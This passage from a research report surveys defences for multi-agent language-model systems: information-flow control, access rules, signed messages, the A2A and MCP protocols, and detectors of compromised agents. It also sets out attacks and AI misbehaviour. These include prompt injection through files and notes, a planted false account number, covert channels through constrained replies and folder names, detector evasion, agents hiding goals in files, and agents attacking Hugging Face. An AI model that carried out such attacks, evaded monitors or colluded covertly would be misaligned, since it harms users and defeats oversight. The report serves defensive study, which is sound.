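| Travel | 70.0% | 73.0% | 41.0% |
| Banking | 98.8% | 37.5% | 52.5% |
| Slack messages | 93.3% | 20.0% | 47.6% |

The middle column shows how much label creep lowers the success rate. Averaged over the four types of task, checks cut the ordinary agent's success rate from 84% to 42%, and FIDES recovers only eight percentage points of that loss. Travel is the exception because most of its tools could run with untrusted inputs. FIDES did worse there because GPT-4o often mishandled the variables. With o1, a stronger reasoning model, FIDES completed 68% of travel tasks.

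Many of the failed banking tasks were ones that FIDES is supposed to block, such as reading a file and carrying out the instructions in it. The approach can also use many more tokens. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) adapted both designs to agents that operate a computer through its screen. The CaMeL version added 1.88 times the unprotected agent's tokens, and the FIDES version added 29.6 times, because it resends the full history to the planner at every step.

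The test's labels also favored the defense, because they were fitted to the attacks in advance. Costa and colleagues marked a data field as untrusted if at least one attack in the benchmark used it. In one task, the user asked the agent to change a password if it found a suspicious transaction. The agent saw only the dates and amounts, which had trusted labels, judged a large amount suspicious and changed the password. In a real account, anyone who sends the user money chooses the amount, so a stranger could trigger the password change without breaking any rule.

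CaMeL and FIDES both trust the planner's model. They can contain a researcher agent with a bad goal, whatever the cause, as long as the software labels everything the agent writes as untrusted. But if the planner acquired a bad goal in training, the software would treat its plan as trusted and carry it out.

### Rules about who can reach what

SEAgent, Ji and colleagues' access control framework from January 2026, monitors the paths between agents without changing how the agents work. As each task runs, it draws a graph with an arrow for every message, tool call and result. Developers label the agents, tools and databases beforehand, for example as verified or unverified, or by how much harm a tool could do. When an agent calls a tool, the software checks the path leading to that call against a list of rules and can allow the call, block it or ask the user.

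One SEAgent rule addresses the confused deputy by blocking any path from an unverified agent to a tool that could do more than minor harm, however many agents are in between. In Ji and colleagues' example, a user installs a search agent from an outside source, and its hidden instructions make it ask the smart lock agent to open the front door. The lock agent is verified and has the right to open the door, but SEAgent blocks the action because the request came from the unverified search agent.

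On AgentDojo, SEAgent reduced the attack success rate from 39% to zero, and it blocked every attack in a second benchmark, but both benchmarks test single agents. The only evidence for the confused deputy rule is the front door example. Ji and colleagues also tested teams of five and nine agents with the rules turned off, and SEAgent completed slightly more tasks than an unprotected team. That result shows that its memory management works well, but the test did not measure how often the rules would block honest teamwork.

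SEAgent allows any action that no rule covers. In the running example, the researcher could put the false number in the notes file today and the payments agent could read it next week. SEAgent starts a new graph for each task, so next week's graph would not include the email. The published rule against prompt injection applies only to text from external tools, and the notes file is internal. The payment would go through unless the company had labelled the file as an unverified database.

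ControlValve, which Jha and colleagues proposed in 2025, fixes the permitted sequences of calls for each task before the system reads anything untrusted. A language model draws a graph of which calls may follow which and writes a plain-language rule for each connection (Villa, Kohno and colleagues, *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI*, 2026). During the task, ordinary software blocks any call that isn't in the graph, and a second model judges whether each remaining call obeys its rule.

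The graph is a hard limit and would probably have stopped the attacks in which a false error message led a team to run a stranger's program. Summarizing a file doesn't require the code-running agent, so a good graph wouldn't include it. But the false account number travels from researcher to planner to payments agent, the same route as every legitimate payment, so the graph would allow it. Only the second model could catch it, and an attacker can try to fool that model too. Villa and colleagues also point out that if the first model writes a rule that is too loose, the gap stays open for the whole task.

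### Typed replies

A designer can also restrict what an agent may say. Suppose the planner only needs to know which supplier an invoice is from, and the company has three suppliers. The software could then accept only one of those three names from the researcher. The researcher can't send instructions, threats or account numbers, because none of them is on the list.

A choice among *n* options carries at most log₂ *n* bits, so a choice among three names carries at most log₂ 3 ≈ 1.6 bits, and a yes or no at most 1. FIDES can include this limit in its labels by ranking types of reply by how much information they can carry. A developer could then let an untrusted yes or no, but not an untrusted sentence, influence a payment. Costa and colleagues did not test this feature because few of the tasks needed it, so its practical value is still unmeasured.

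A compromised researcher agent can still choose the wrong name. If the payments agent takes account numbers from the register, the worst outcome is that the company pays a real supplier, but the wrong one. That is much easier to correct than a payment to a stranger, unless the attacker is one of the suppliers.

The limit also applies to each reply separately. An eight-digit account number contains about 26.6 bits, so 17 replies would be enough to send one. This would work only if a second compromised agent decoded the replies, since an honest planner would see just a list of suppliers. If the researcher may also decline to answer, it has four options instead of three and can send 2 bits per reply. Its response time could convey additional information.

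### Memory and the right to write

The same principles apply to stored notes. Costa and colleagues mention an integrity label that lists everyone who could have written a piece of data. When data from two sources is combined, the new label lists the writers of both. In the company's shared notes file, any of the four agents could have changed any line, so every line's label would correctly list all four and be almost useless.

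Giving each agent its own file, which the others can read but not change, makes the labels informative. The label on a line in the planner's file would list only the planner, or also the researcher if the planner had used the researcher's notes. The company could then require that payment details come from a source that no agent can write to, such as the register. A signature could show who wrote a line, but the software would still have to track whose information the writer had used.

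SEAgent gives each agent a separate memory that stores past requests and tool results unchanged. A language model chooses which entries to retrieve but can't rewrite them, and the software restores each entry's original links in the graph. This would preserve the unfamiliar email address that two rounds of summarizing removed from the Harlow Paper note. The drawback is that the agents can't condense their memories.

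Jing and colleagues think that dividing memory and privileges may be more durable than filtering prompts. But the division has to cover every place where an agent can write. When Das and colleagues removed their agents' memory tool, the agents usually left their harmful goals in an ordinary file instead.

### Where the proofs stop

Some attacks stay within what the user has allowed. One AgentDojo task asks the agent to read a file and follow its instructions precisely. In two trials reported in *The LLMbda Calculus*, CaMeL's privileged model responded with a program that could call whichever tool the file specified. Whoever wrote the file then controlled the agent, although no untrusted text had reached the planner. A policy could have blocked the resulting actions, but the user had asked the agent to follow the file's instructions. According to the same paper, four independently built systems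 fail on much the same few cases, which suggests a limit of isolation as an approach.

A person has to decide such cases, and label creep produces many of them. Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, argue that isolation designs reduce the number of actions people have to approve, a benefit missed by comparisons based only on completed tasks. Cautious companies already require a person to approve every consequential action, so a system that can prove some actions safe saves work. Their agent, Prudentia, takes the rules into account when it plans, which reduced approvals by a factor of up to 1.9 on AgentDojo.

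Prudentia can also ask the user to endorse a text instead of approving each action that follows from it. An email with ten tasks then needs one question instead of ten, but the user vouches for all ten tasks at once, including any an attacker has added. The study counts how often the agent has to ask on tasks without attacks and assumes the user says yes, so it doesn't measure how often people notice a bad request.

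A manager asked to approve each request may well miss the malicious one. If 199 out of 200 requests are legitimate, a manager who approves everything unread will be right 99.5% of the time. SEAgent also gives users an option to always allow a particular pattern. If the manager chose it for payments based on the researcher's notes, payments to the false account number would no longer need approval.

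The software can also miss a dependency. Suppose a program sets "approved" to yes, then changes it to no if an email contains a complaint. When there is no complaint, CaMeL's interpreter may still treat the yes as trusted, although it depends on what the email says. Multi-CaMeL inherits this flaw. Its proof assumes an interpreter that tracks every such dependency, which the current one doesn't. The proof also covers only teams in which each agent takes orders from one other agent, so it doesn't extend to shared memory or to agents that message each other freely.

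Other gaps come from parts of a system that its designers didn't think of as channels. IsolateGPT confines each tool to its own compartment, but Ji and colleagues found that it also created unnamed compartments for intermediate steps and didn't check their permissions properly. A poisoned text in one of them opened the front door. At OpenAI, agents that were meant to work alone exchanged their first messages through the names of folders on a download server. Labeling every message and file would not have stopped them unless someone had labeled the folder names too.

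## Authentication: what agent identity and signed messages establish

Many isolation rules depend on who sent a message. SEAgent, for example, blocks certain requests from unverified agents, which works only if an unverified agent can't pose as a verified one. Authentication is very good at the narrow task of preventing such impersonation, but the main agent protocols leave much of it optional.

### How a signature works

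A digital signature uses a pair of keys. The planner keeps its private key secret and publishes the matching public key. In a toy version of RSA, a widely used method, the public key is the pair (33, 3) and the private key is 7. To sign the number 4, the planner calculates 4⁷ = 16,384, divides by 33 and keeps the remainder, 16. The payments agent receives the 4 and the signature 16. It calculates 16³ = 4,096, divides by 33 and gets a remainder of 4, which matches the number it received. If someone had changed the 4 to a 5 on the way, the remainder would not match.

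Real keys use numbers hundreds of digits long, so working out the private key from the public one is impractical. Because messages can be long, software signs a hash of the message rather than the whole message. A hash is a short fingerprint that changes completely if even one character of the message changes.

Ordinary software, not the language model, should check signatures. Anyone could have written the words "signature valid" in the text a model reads. A model may also skip the check, as one agent at OpenAI did. Software can prevent this by discarding messages that fail the check before the model sees them.

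### Replays and delegation

A valid signature doesn't show that a message is new. If the planner signs "Pay invoice 118" and someone sends a copy a day later, the copy's signature is still valid. To prevent such replays, the planner's software adds an expiry time and a nonce, a random number that it uses only once. The payments agent's software rejects any message whose nonce it has already recorded, and can delete each nonce when its message expires.

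The signature should also cover the recipient's name. Otherwise an agent could take a signed order that the planner sent to the writer agent and present it to the payments agent. According to *A2A Protocol*, an unofficial wiki, an add-on called Oktsec signs the sender, recipient, content and time together.

A signed delegation token can also limit what the sender may ask for. The user's software might issue one that lets the planner pay invoice 118 with the bank tool, up to €500, until five o'clock. The planner can pass a narrower permission to the payments agent but can't widen it, because the software checks every link in the chain back to the user. If the token names its holder, another agent can't use a stolen copy without the holder's private key.

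A token that specifies only a task, a tool and an expiry still allows a payment to the wrong account. Adding the account number to the token helps only if the number comes from a reliable source. The researcher's false note has no effect if the user's software takes the number from the supplier register, but if the planner copies it from the notes file, the token will contain the false number under a valid signature.

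### What the payments agent can verify

Suppose the company gives each of its four agents a key and checks every message:

| Event | Result of the check | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| An outsider sends an order in the planner's name | Signature doesn't match | Refused |
| Someone changes the account number in the planner's order on the way | Signature doesn't match | Refused |
| Someone sends a copy of an old order | Nonce already used | Refused |
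| The researcher uses a token issued to the planner | Wrong holder | Refused |
| The researcher signs its false note, and the planner signs an order based on it | Everything matches | Paid |

In the last case, authentication worked. The researcher did write the note, the planner did order the payment, and nobody altered either message on the way.

Authentication therefore stops impersonation and tampering in transit. It also helps the company trace the false note to the researcher and revoke its key, so that later messages signed with that key fail verification. It doesn't show whether the note is true or whether the researcher is compromised. The company should also be careful about blaming the researcher, because a signature proves only that someone used its key. A thief may have used the key, or the researcher may have repeated a forged email it took to be real.

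Signatures can also make agents too trusting. Suppose that out of 1,000 notes with the researcher's name on them, outsiders forged 10 and the researcher wrote another 10 that are false. Signatures remove the 10 forgeries. But if a "verified" label makes the other agents twice as likely to act on a note, the company will act on as many false notes as before. The trust scores in Abedini and colleagues' experiments had a similar effect when an attacker earned high scores by behaving well during the warm-up.

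### What Agent2Agent requires

Google introduced the Agent2Agent (A2A) protocol in 2025 so that agents from different developers could work together. An agent that accepts tasks publishes an agent card, a file that lists its name, skills, address and accepted forms of authentication. Other agents read the card to decide whether and how to contact it.

Descriptions of A2A's security vary widely. Laws, Oprea and Nita-Rotaru (2026), in *Attacks and Mitigations for Distributed Governance of Agentic AI under Byzantine Adversaries*, write that neither A2A nor the Model Context Protocol has built-in security. *Proposal for Improving Google A2A Protocol* (2025) describes A2A agents as authenticating each other with signed tokens and OAuth 2.0, a standard for giving software limited access to an account. The rules in A2A Protocol's *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification*, version 1.0, fall somewhere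 in between:

| Measure | Status in A2A 1.0 |
|---|---|
| Encrypt connections in production | Required |
| Check the other server's certificate | Recommended |
| Declare which forms of authentication the agent accepts | Optional |
| Authenticate each incoming request according to that declaration | Required |
| Check authorization for every operation | Required, but each agent sets its own rules |
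| Sign the agent card | Optional |
| Check a signature before trusting a card | Recommended |
| Keep an audit trail of sensitive operations | Recommended |

Under the rule on authenticating requests, an agent must enforce the requirements it declares, but it doesn't have to declare any.

A valid signature on a card also doesn't prove by itself that the card came from the company it names. The signature can include the address of the public key used to check it, so an attacker who swaps the card could sign the fake with a new key and give that key's address, and the signature would verify. The client is protected only if it already knows which keys belong to the company it wants to deal with, and A2A makes keeping a list of trusted keys optional. Ghumare (2026), in *A2A v1.0*, a guide published by the Agentic AI Foundation, likewise says that signing protects a card's integrity, but the client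 still has to decide whether it trusts the organisation behind the key.

Ghumare also warns that the card's text goes into the client model's context, so its descriptions can contain a prompt injection. A hostile company can still give such a card a valid signature.

Stored messages can also lose the proof of who sent them. According to A2A Protocol's *Enterprise-Ready Features for A2A Agents*, an earlier security guide, agents establish the sender's identity through the connection and the credentials sent with each request, not in the messages themselves. That is enough when a message arrives, but if the payments agent saves the text to the notes file, nothing saved with it proves who sent it. The company might have a log of the connection, but another company would have to trust that log. A signature on the message itself avoids this problem because anyone with the public key can check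 it.

A2A has some provisions for permissions that pass along a chain of agents. If an agent needs a password or a person's approval partway through a task, it can pause and ask its client, which can pass the request further up the chain. The specification recommends sending the resulting credential directly to the agent that needs it, because otherwise every agent in between could read it. If the credential travels through the chain, only the agent that asked for it should be able to use it.

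### What the Model Context Protocol requires

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) connects agents to tools and data rather than to each other. Agents can still influence their peers through it, because several agents can read and write the same store through one MCP server.

The March 2025 revision of the Model Context Protocol makes authorization optional, and the June revision keeps that wording. Software that supports authorization over the web should follow the protocol's rules for it. Local tools that communicate through standard input and output should instead take their credentials from the environment. If the company's four agents run in one environment with the same credentials, such a tool may be unable to tell them apart.

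The July 2026 revision of the Model Context Protocol brings authorization closer to how businesses ordinarily use OAuth and OpenID Connect, a standard for logging in with an existing account, according to the protocol's blog (Model Context Protocol, 2026). The changelog (Model Context Protocol, 2026) also recommends that clients identify themselves on each request. This helps with logging, but a self-reported name does not prove identity.

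The same revision removed sessions, which had let a server link several requests from one client. A server that needs to keep state between calls now issues a handle, and the client passes it back as an ordinary tool argument. The handle may therefore end up in an agent's context, and the agent could copy it into the shared notes. A well-designed server would check both that the handle is valid and who is presenting it.

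### Whether agents check in practice

OWASP, a non-profit that publishes lists of common security risks, includes insecure communication between agents in its 2026 list for agentic applications. But nobody seems to have published a good count of how many deployed agents verify their peers. Lumar's *A2A agent card*, the documentation for a tool that checks cards, notes that nobody had independently measured the cards' adoption as of July 2026.

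At least one framework leaves these checks off by default. AG2's *Card Signing* explains that signing an agent's own card and verifying other agents' cards are separate, opt-in settings. A developer could therefore publish a signed card while accepting unsigned ones from other agents.

A survey could measure how often clients fail to verify signatures by offering agents a card with an invalid signature and counting how many connect anyway. Counting the signed cards on the web would be easy, but it wouldn't show whether clients check them.

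Standards for agent identity are also at an early stage. A draft at the IETF, which develops many internet standards, proposes the OpenA2A AIP protocol to complement A2A and MCP. The longer name distinguishes it from other drafts that use the abbreviation AIP. Anyone can submit a draft, and drafts expire after at most six months, so the number of drafts is a sign of interest rather than agreement.

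### SAGA

Syros, Suri and colleagues (2025), in *SAGA*, built and tested a system that makes authentication compulsory and lets owners control who may contact their agents. It works as follows:

1. A person registers with a central registry, the Provider, after an outside service has confirmed that they are human. The person then registers their agents and gives each one a contact policy, which lists who may contact it and how many one-time keys each contact may use.
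2. When the planner wants to reach the payments agent, it asks the Provider. If the policy allows the contact, the Provider hands over one of the payments agent's one-time keys.
3. Each agent combines its own private key with the other's public key. Both calculations give the same secret, which nobody else can compute.
4. The payments agent uses the secret to encrypt an access token for the planner. The token contains a nonce, the times of issue and expiry, a maximum number of requests, and the planner's public key.
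5. The planner attaches the token to each request. The payments agent checks the holder, expiry and request count without contacting the Provider again.

Syros and colleagues tried eight attacks on SAGA. It stopped seven, including attempts to use expired tokens, attempts to use tokens stolen from another agent, and an agent's attempt to register copies of itself. In the eighth, the attacker had a valid token, and SAGA accepted its messages until the token ran out.

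The eighth attack is the closest to the case of the compromised researcher. A compromised agent keeps its identity, its contacts and its tokens. If the policy allows 15 one-time keys and each token allows 10 requests, the agent can send 150 messages before it runs out. Both numbers appear as settings in the paper.

Syros and colleagues argue that these limits would contain attacks that spread from agent to agent. The contact policy could do this because it limits how many peers a compromised agent can reach, which lowers the attack's reproduction number. The limit on requests helps less because a single message may be enough to compromise a peer.

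The token also restricts which agents can contact each other more than what they can say. None of its listed fields specifies a task or a tool, although Syros and colleagues describe it as limited to a specific task. The payments agent would still need its own rules about what the planner may ask it to do.

Revocation may not take effect immediately either. According to the paper, a token stops working when the owner deactivates the agent that holds it. But the check in step 5 covers only the token, so unless the payments agent is notified of the deactivation some other way, it could accept the token until it expires. Short expiry times reduce this risk but require more requests to the Provider.

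With two agents and the Provider on three different continents, SAGA added 0.165 seconds to tasks that took between 28 seconds and six minutes, an increase of at most 0.6%. The agents completed all of their tasks. However, neither these tests nor the eight attacks measured whether an agent would believe a false message from a permitted peer, which SAGA doesn't try to prevent.

The design also depends on an honest Provider. Laws and colleagues, two of whom also worked on SAGA, showed that a compromised one could skip the check that a new user is human, hand out extra keys, leak owners' personal data, or quietly ignore a request to revoke an agent. They tested several remedies:

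| Version of the Provider | Throughput compared with SAGA on the most common requests |
|---|---|
| Several copies that must agree on every operation, even if some are hostile | About 1% |
| Software that monitors the Provider's logs | About 95% |
| Agents that send test requests and check the answers | About 85% |

Monitoring and test requests have manageable overhead, but they detect misconduct rather than prevent it. They can't recover an email address or password that the Provider has already leaked. Laws and colleagues therefore also propose a mixed design that reserves the slow, agreement-based version for the most powerful agents, which in the running example would be the payments agent.

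### Signatures on stored notes

Unlike A2A's proof of who is at the other end of a connection, a signature on a stored note can still be checked after the conversation ends. When the researcher writes in the notes file that Harlow Paper has a new account, its software can sign the text, the time and the address of the email it came from. Months later, the payments agent can confirm that the researcher wrote exactly those words.

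But the signature links the note to the researcher only while the words stay the same. Any paraphrase, even a faithful one, has a different hash, so when the system condensed the note for shared memory, the researcher's signature no longer matched the text.

The software that writes the summary can sign it and list the hashes of the notes it used. A reader can then follow this chain back to the original, if the company keeps it. The chain proves which notes went into the summary, but not that the summary is faithful to them, because every signature would still verify if a model left out the word "unconfirmed".

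Authentication also can't show which note a particular statement came from. *Seven Security Challenges That Must be Solved in Cross-domain Multi-agent LLM Systems* (Ko, Jeong and colleagues, 2025) argues that a model mixes its inputs internally, so its output has no label identifying the source. Software can record everything the model read, but must then treat all of it as a possible source. When agents belong to different companies, the records are also in separate logs, and neither company may be able to see the whole chain.

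Because of this, acting on the links after revoking an agent's key can mean losing much of the memory. Suppose each daily summary condenses 20 notes and each monthly summary condenses 20 daily ones. If the revoked agent wrote 1% of the notes, scattered at random, then about 18% of the daily summaries (1 − 0.99²⁰) and 98% of the monthly ones (1 − 0.99⁴⁰⁰) depend on at least one of its notes. The company would have to distrust nearly all of its long-term memory. In a similar test, the memory system LinEra lost most of its summaries.

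The company might want to keep notes that the researcher wrote before it was compromised. To do that, it has to know when the compromise happened. It also can't rely on the researcher's own dates, because a compromised agent can backdate a note, so the software that stores the notes should add and sign its own timestamp.

It is better not to let the model rewrite facts like account numbers. Software can keep the number in a separate signed field, along with its source and the word "unconfirmed", and copy the field unchanged into every summary while the model paraphrases the rest. The bank tool could then refuse any account number without a signature from the person who maintains the supplier register, even if the number had a valid signature from the researcher.

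### Accountable owners and their privacy

Anyone can create a key pair for free in a fraction of a second, so a valid signature from an unknown key shows only that the message's sender controls that key. The three fake auditors on Microsoft's platform could each have had a key and signed every message correctly.

Syros and colleagues claim that SAGA prevents such attacks because every agent has a unique, registered identity. Unique identities alone don't prevent them, since one person can register several agents. But each agent's identifier begins with its owner's, so the victim's software could detect that the three auditors belong to one person and count them as a single witness. This check would not catch an attacker with three accomplices or three stolen accounts, because each auditor would appear to have a different owner.

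Tying agents to a person or firm also gives owners a reason to behave, because a ban can cover all of an owner's agents and a victim knows whom to sue. This works best against deliberate attacks. It helps much less when a web page has compromised an agent, or when an agent acquired a bad goal in training, because the owner may be honest and unaware of the problem. The agents that attacked Hugging Face all belonged to OpenAI, but a peer that confirmed this would still not have known which messages were safe to act on.

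Accountability also reduces privacy. SAGA uses the owner's email address as the first part of each agent's identifier, so every peer the agent contacts learns the address. The Provider can observe which agents look each other up, and a person whose agent contacts a clinic or a divorce lawyer may not want anyone to have that record.

IETF's *Agent-SD-JWT* (2026), another draft, would let agents reveal only part of a signed card, an approach called selective disclosure. The issuer combines each statement on the card with a random value, hashes the result and signs the list of hashes. The agent then reveals the statements it chooses, along with their random values. A peer can recompute the hashes of those statements and compare them with the signed list, but it learns nothing useful about the statements the agent withholds. For instance, an agent could prove that a registered company owns it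 without naming the company.

Two peers that receive the same signed list can tell that they are dealing with the same agent. Giving the agent a fresh list for each contact would prevent this, but it could also hide that three auditor agents have the same owner. As a compromise, the registry could give each owner a different pseudonym for each company they deal with, and use it for all of that owner's agents. A company could then count the three auditors as one witness, and two companies couldn't match their records by pseudonym. The registry, and anyone who broke into it, would still know who is behind each pseudonym.

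## Experiments on defences: filters, detectors, instructions and training

Signatures can't show whether a message from a permitted peer is true, so some defences are meant either to make agents harder to persuade or to identify the agent misleading them. Nobody can prove that such a defence works, so it has to be tested. The two most important measurements are how often it lets a hostile message through and how often it blocks an honest one.

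### Warnings and planted memories

*Multi-Agent Security Tax* (Peigné, Kniejski and colleagues, 2025) measured both kinds of error in a simulated chemistry lab run by seven agents, using five OpenAI models from 2024. Once the agents had started a harmless research task, the researchers sent one of them an instruction meant to cause an explosion. They never sent it to the manager, whose orders carried authority, or to the agent that operated the lab robot, which would probably have obeyed without involving the others. The attack succeeded if an agent told the robot to carry out the dangerous step.

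The researchers tried two kinds of defence, each in a passive and an active version. The first added a general warning to every agent's standing instructions to watch for manipulation. The second planted a false memory at the start of the agent's history, in which it received an unrelated harmful request and refused. In the active versions, the agent also alerted its peers.

In a separate test, Peigné and colleagues gave 30 agents with realistic message histories six requests that were odd but harmless, and counted how often they complied. These are the averages over the five models:

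| Defence | Attack succeeded | Agent accepted an odd but harmless request |
|---|---|---|
| None | 23.3% | 87.1% |
| Warning | 12.8% | 52.3% |
| Warning, plus alerting peers | 12.2% | 60.7% |
| Planted memory of refusing | 16.7% | 87.5% |
| Planted memory of refusing and alerting peers | 10.0% | 87.6% |

Planted memories and warnings both reduced attacks, but only the warnings made agents much less cooperative. It is less certain which defence reduced attacks more. In 180 simulations each, there were 18 explosions with the best planted memory and 22 with the best warning, a difference that could easily be chance.

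The results behind these averages differed widely between models. With the August 2024 version of GPT-4o, the active warning cut the attack success rate from 19.4% to zero, but the model also accepted only 16.7% of the odd requests, down from 91.7%. With GPT-3.5, the attack success rate rose from 13.9% without a warning to 27.8% with the passive warning and 33.3% with the active one, though each of these rates comes from only 36 simulations.

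A planted memory may reduce cooperation less than a warning does because it gives the agent an example of what to refuse, while a warning leaves the agent to guess what counts as suspicious. But the example may also have matched the attacks unusually closely. The active planted memory and the sample attacks printed in the paper all start by claiming urgency, so agents may have learned mainly to distrust urgent demands. They might then miss the false account number in the running example, which arrives in a calm, routine note.

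The drop from 87% to 52% also overstates how much ordinary work a team would lose, because the test used only odd requests. Suppose 5% of a team's requests are odd and agents accept all the others. The passive warning would then lower the overall acceptance rate from 99.4% to 97.6%. That could still be a serious loss if the odd requests are the important ones, such as a change of plan in an emergency. Peigné and colleagues acknowledge that compliance is only a rough measure of how well a team works together, and that they tried only simple attacks.

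### Detectors that read the message graph

Instead of making every agent more suspicious, a separate program can watch the whole team. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *G-Safeguard*, built one that works as follows:

1. After each round of discussion, software converts every agent's messages into embeddings, which are lists of numbers that place texts with similar meanings close together.
2. It draws a graph with a point for each agent and a line for each connection between agents.
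3. A graph neural network, a model designed for such graphs, combines each agent's numbers with those of the agents it reads. It then estimates the probability that the agent is compromised.
4. If the network flags an agent, the software removes that agent's outgoing connections for the next round. The agent can still read messages, but its peers no longer receive its own.

The researchers trained the detector only on conversations between GPT-4o mini agents, and they knew which agents were the attackers. It also worked on teams that used other models or had more members.

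In randomly connected teams of GPT-4o mini agents answering common-sense questions, the share of agents giving wrong or malicious outputs rose from 29% to 54% over three rounds. With G-Safeguard, it stayed at 29%. In a team of 65 agents, G-Safeguard reduced the share after three rounds from 51% to 12%, although it was trained only on teams of eight.

When attackers used misleading tools against teams running on Claude 3.5 Haiku, more agents misbehaved with G-Safeguard than without it in all four topologies (29% compared with 21% in the chain, for example). One possible reason is that G-Safeguard silenced honest agents that would have corrected the others.

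G-Safeguard also acts only after a round of messages, so some agents have already read the hostile text. Wang and colleagues accept this limit and aim to stop further spread. That may be enough in a long debate, but not for the payments agent, which can move money after reading one false number.

### Most alarms are false when attacks are rare

Suppose that 1 message in 1,000 is hostile, and that a detector catches 95% of hostile messages and wrongly flags 2% of honest ones. Out of 100,000 messages, 100 are hostile, and the detector flags 95 of them. It also flags 1,998 of the 99,900 honest ones. The share of alarms that are right is therefore

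95 / (95 + 1,998) = 4.5%

For half of the alarms to be right, the detector could wrongly flag only about 1 in 1,000 honest messages. Even if only 4.5% of alarms are right, a flagged message is 45 times as likely to be hostile as a random one. That would justify a quick second check, but it would be a poor reason to cut off an agent, because about 21 in 22 such decisions would be mistakes.

Measured false-alarm rates can be much higher than 2%. In *When Agents Go Rogue*, Xu, Tan and colleagues (2026) tested G-Safeguard against attacks designed to look harmless. It wrongly flagged 20% to 26% of honest agents in teams that worked in rounds, and 45% to 50% in teams whose agents acted whenever a task arrived, as many real teams do. Results varied widely between runs, and the researchers were promoting a rival detector, so G-Safeguard might do better in other tests.

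If errors are independent, a company with four honest agents and no attacker would lose at least one agent in 59% of checks at a 20% error rate (1 − 0.8⁴), and in 19% at a 5% error rate.

Laboratory tests can understate the share of alarms that would be false in practice because they contain so many attackers. Xu and colleagues compromised up to 40% of the agents. On common-sense questions in teams that worked in rounds, 72% of G-Safeguard's alarms were correct, compared with 96% for their own detector, AcMAS. If only 1 agent in 1,000 were compromised and the error rates stayed the same, 0.4% of G-Safeguard's alarms and 2.3% of AcMAS's would be correct.

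### Cutting off, repairing or replacing an agent

Removing an agent does the least harm when its peers can do the same job. Xu and colleagues also tested a team of five specialists, including one that found documents and one that wrote the final answer, on questions requiring several documents. When G-Safeguard cut off suspect agents, the team produced a final answer, right or wrong, in only 68% of tasks.

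AcMAS tries to repair agents instead. As an agent's model finishes a reply, AcMAS compares the model's internal state with the average state in runs without attacks. If the two differ by more than a set amount, it pushes the state back towards the average and has the model write the reply again. This requires access to the model's internals, which a company that rents a model over the internet usually doesn't have. AcMAS wrongly flagged 4% to 7% of honest agents.

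To separate the detector's effect from the response's, Xu and colleagues kept AcMAS's detector but cut off the agents it flagged. The share of tasks with a final answer fell from 98% to 68%, and attack success rose from 5% to 15%. Oddly, these are exactly G-Safeguard's results on the same task, although G-Safeguard wrongly flagged five times as many honest agents. Unless the match is a coincidence or an error, most of the lost work came from removing compromised agents whose jobs no other agent could do.

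In the running example, cutting off the researcher would leave the planner with no information from the web. Cutting off the payments agent would stop its reports to the planner, but G-Safeguard removes only connections between agents, so the payments agent could still move money. A company would need a separate way to suspend the agent's bank access.

*INFA-Guard* (Zhou, Lu and colleagues, 2026) adds a distinction between the original attackers and the honest agents they have misled, which keep spreading the false claim after the attackers are gone. When a defence dealt only with the attackers, the share of misbehaving agents after three rounds was 11% higher in a memory attack and 30% higher in a tool attack than when it dealt with both groups.

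INFA-Guard replaces suspected attackers with copies of an agent it has classified as safe, and uses a language model to clean up the replies of misled agents. After three rounds of the tool attack on GPT-4o mini agents, 67.5% misbehaved with no defence, 13.1% with G-Safeguard and 2.1% with INFA-Guard. In the memory attack, the figures were 38.3%, 18.0% and 6.1%. On school mathematics, the figure was 6.7% with either defence.

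Replacing a compromised agent with a copy of a safe one suits a debate, where agents are nearly interchangeable, but it could be dangerous in the company. INFA-Guard copies the safe agent's role, memory and tools along with its model, so if it replaced the researcher with a copy of the payments agent, two agents would have access to the bank. A fresh copy of the researcher with an empty memory would be safer, but INFA-Guard would need a clean version of each role.

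*PropGuard* (2026) also aims to trace how the influence spread from agent to agent before repairing the damage. This is sensible because, in the example, the false number would by then have reached the writer's document and the planner's order.

### When attackers adapt to the detector

A detector can do well in a test because the attackers were easy to recognise. *When Embedding-Based Defenses Fail* (Zhang, Zheng and Chen, 2026) tested G-Safeguard against attackers that had adapted to detectors of this kind, and found that it often gave little or no benefit. Under these attacks, teams running on a small Llama model answered 38.8% of general-knowledge questions correctly with no defence and 39.3% with G-Safeguard. G-Safeguard helped in some other cases, particularly on school mathematics.

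The paper's own defence uses the model's confidence, calculated from the probabilities it assigns to each word it writes. The software withholds low-confidence messages, or labels them so that other agents give them less weight. This raised accuracy on the same questions to 52.7%. But when the software let every message through, confidence hardly distinguished attackers from honest agents by the third round, because the honest agents had started repeating what the attackers said. The difference in confidence faded faster in densely connected teams, which is a reason to intervene early.

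Zhang and colleagues designed their attacks to get past detectors based on meaning, so the attacks are a weaker test of a defence based on confidence. A model can also assign high confidence to a false account number that it copies from an email, since copying digits is easy.

### Checking notes in memory

Detectors that read messages can miss influence that passes through shared memory, because the agent that wrote a harmful note may have sent no messages for weeks. INFA-Guard assumes that a misled agent must have a suspicious neighbour. If it can't find one, it may reverse its finding and clear the agent, or flag a neighbour anyway.

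Xiong, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *MAPLE-Guard*, check the notes themselves at four points:

- When an agent writes a note, the software can reject it, quarantine it, mark it as unverified or accept it.
- When an agent searches memory, the software ranks notes by relevance, past usefulness, trust and risk, and withholds the riskiest.
- Before a note moves from private to shared memory, it has to pass a stricter check.
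- Before another agent reuses a shared note, the software confirms that the note is still active and that this agent may see it.

The risk score is a weighted sum of eight signals and ranges from 0 to 1. The note's origin adds up to 0.24, and the record of how it passed between agents adds up to 0.20. Other signals include instructions in the text and claims that somebody has already validated the note. Ordinary code calculates the score from records and lists of phrases. A score of 0.48 or more blocks retrieval, and a score of 0.34 or more blocks a move to shared memory. Separate rules can block notes with lower scores.

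The Harlow Paper note contains no instructions and doesn't claim that anyone has validated it, so it would probably score too low to be blocked. However, one of the separate rules keeps any note labelled as external out of shared memory. This would stop the false number from reaching the payments agent that way, but it would also stop a correct number from the same email. If an agent dropped the label when rewriting the note, the rule would no longer apply.

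Xiong and colleagues tested teams of eight agents, three of them attackers, on five sets of tasks, each with a different attack. The table shows how often an honest agent retrieved a poisoned note and then failed the task. All the agents in these runs used Gemma 4 31B. PIGuard is an existing filter that screens retrieved text for injected instructions.

| Tasks | No defence | G-Safeguard | PIGuard | MAPLE-Guard |
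|---|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 75.1% | 77.7% | 55.6% | 5.8% |
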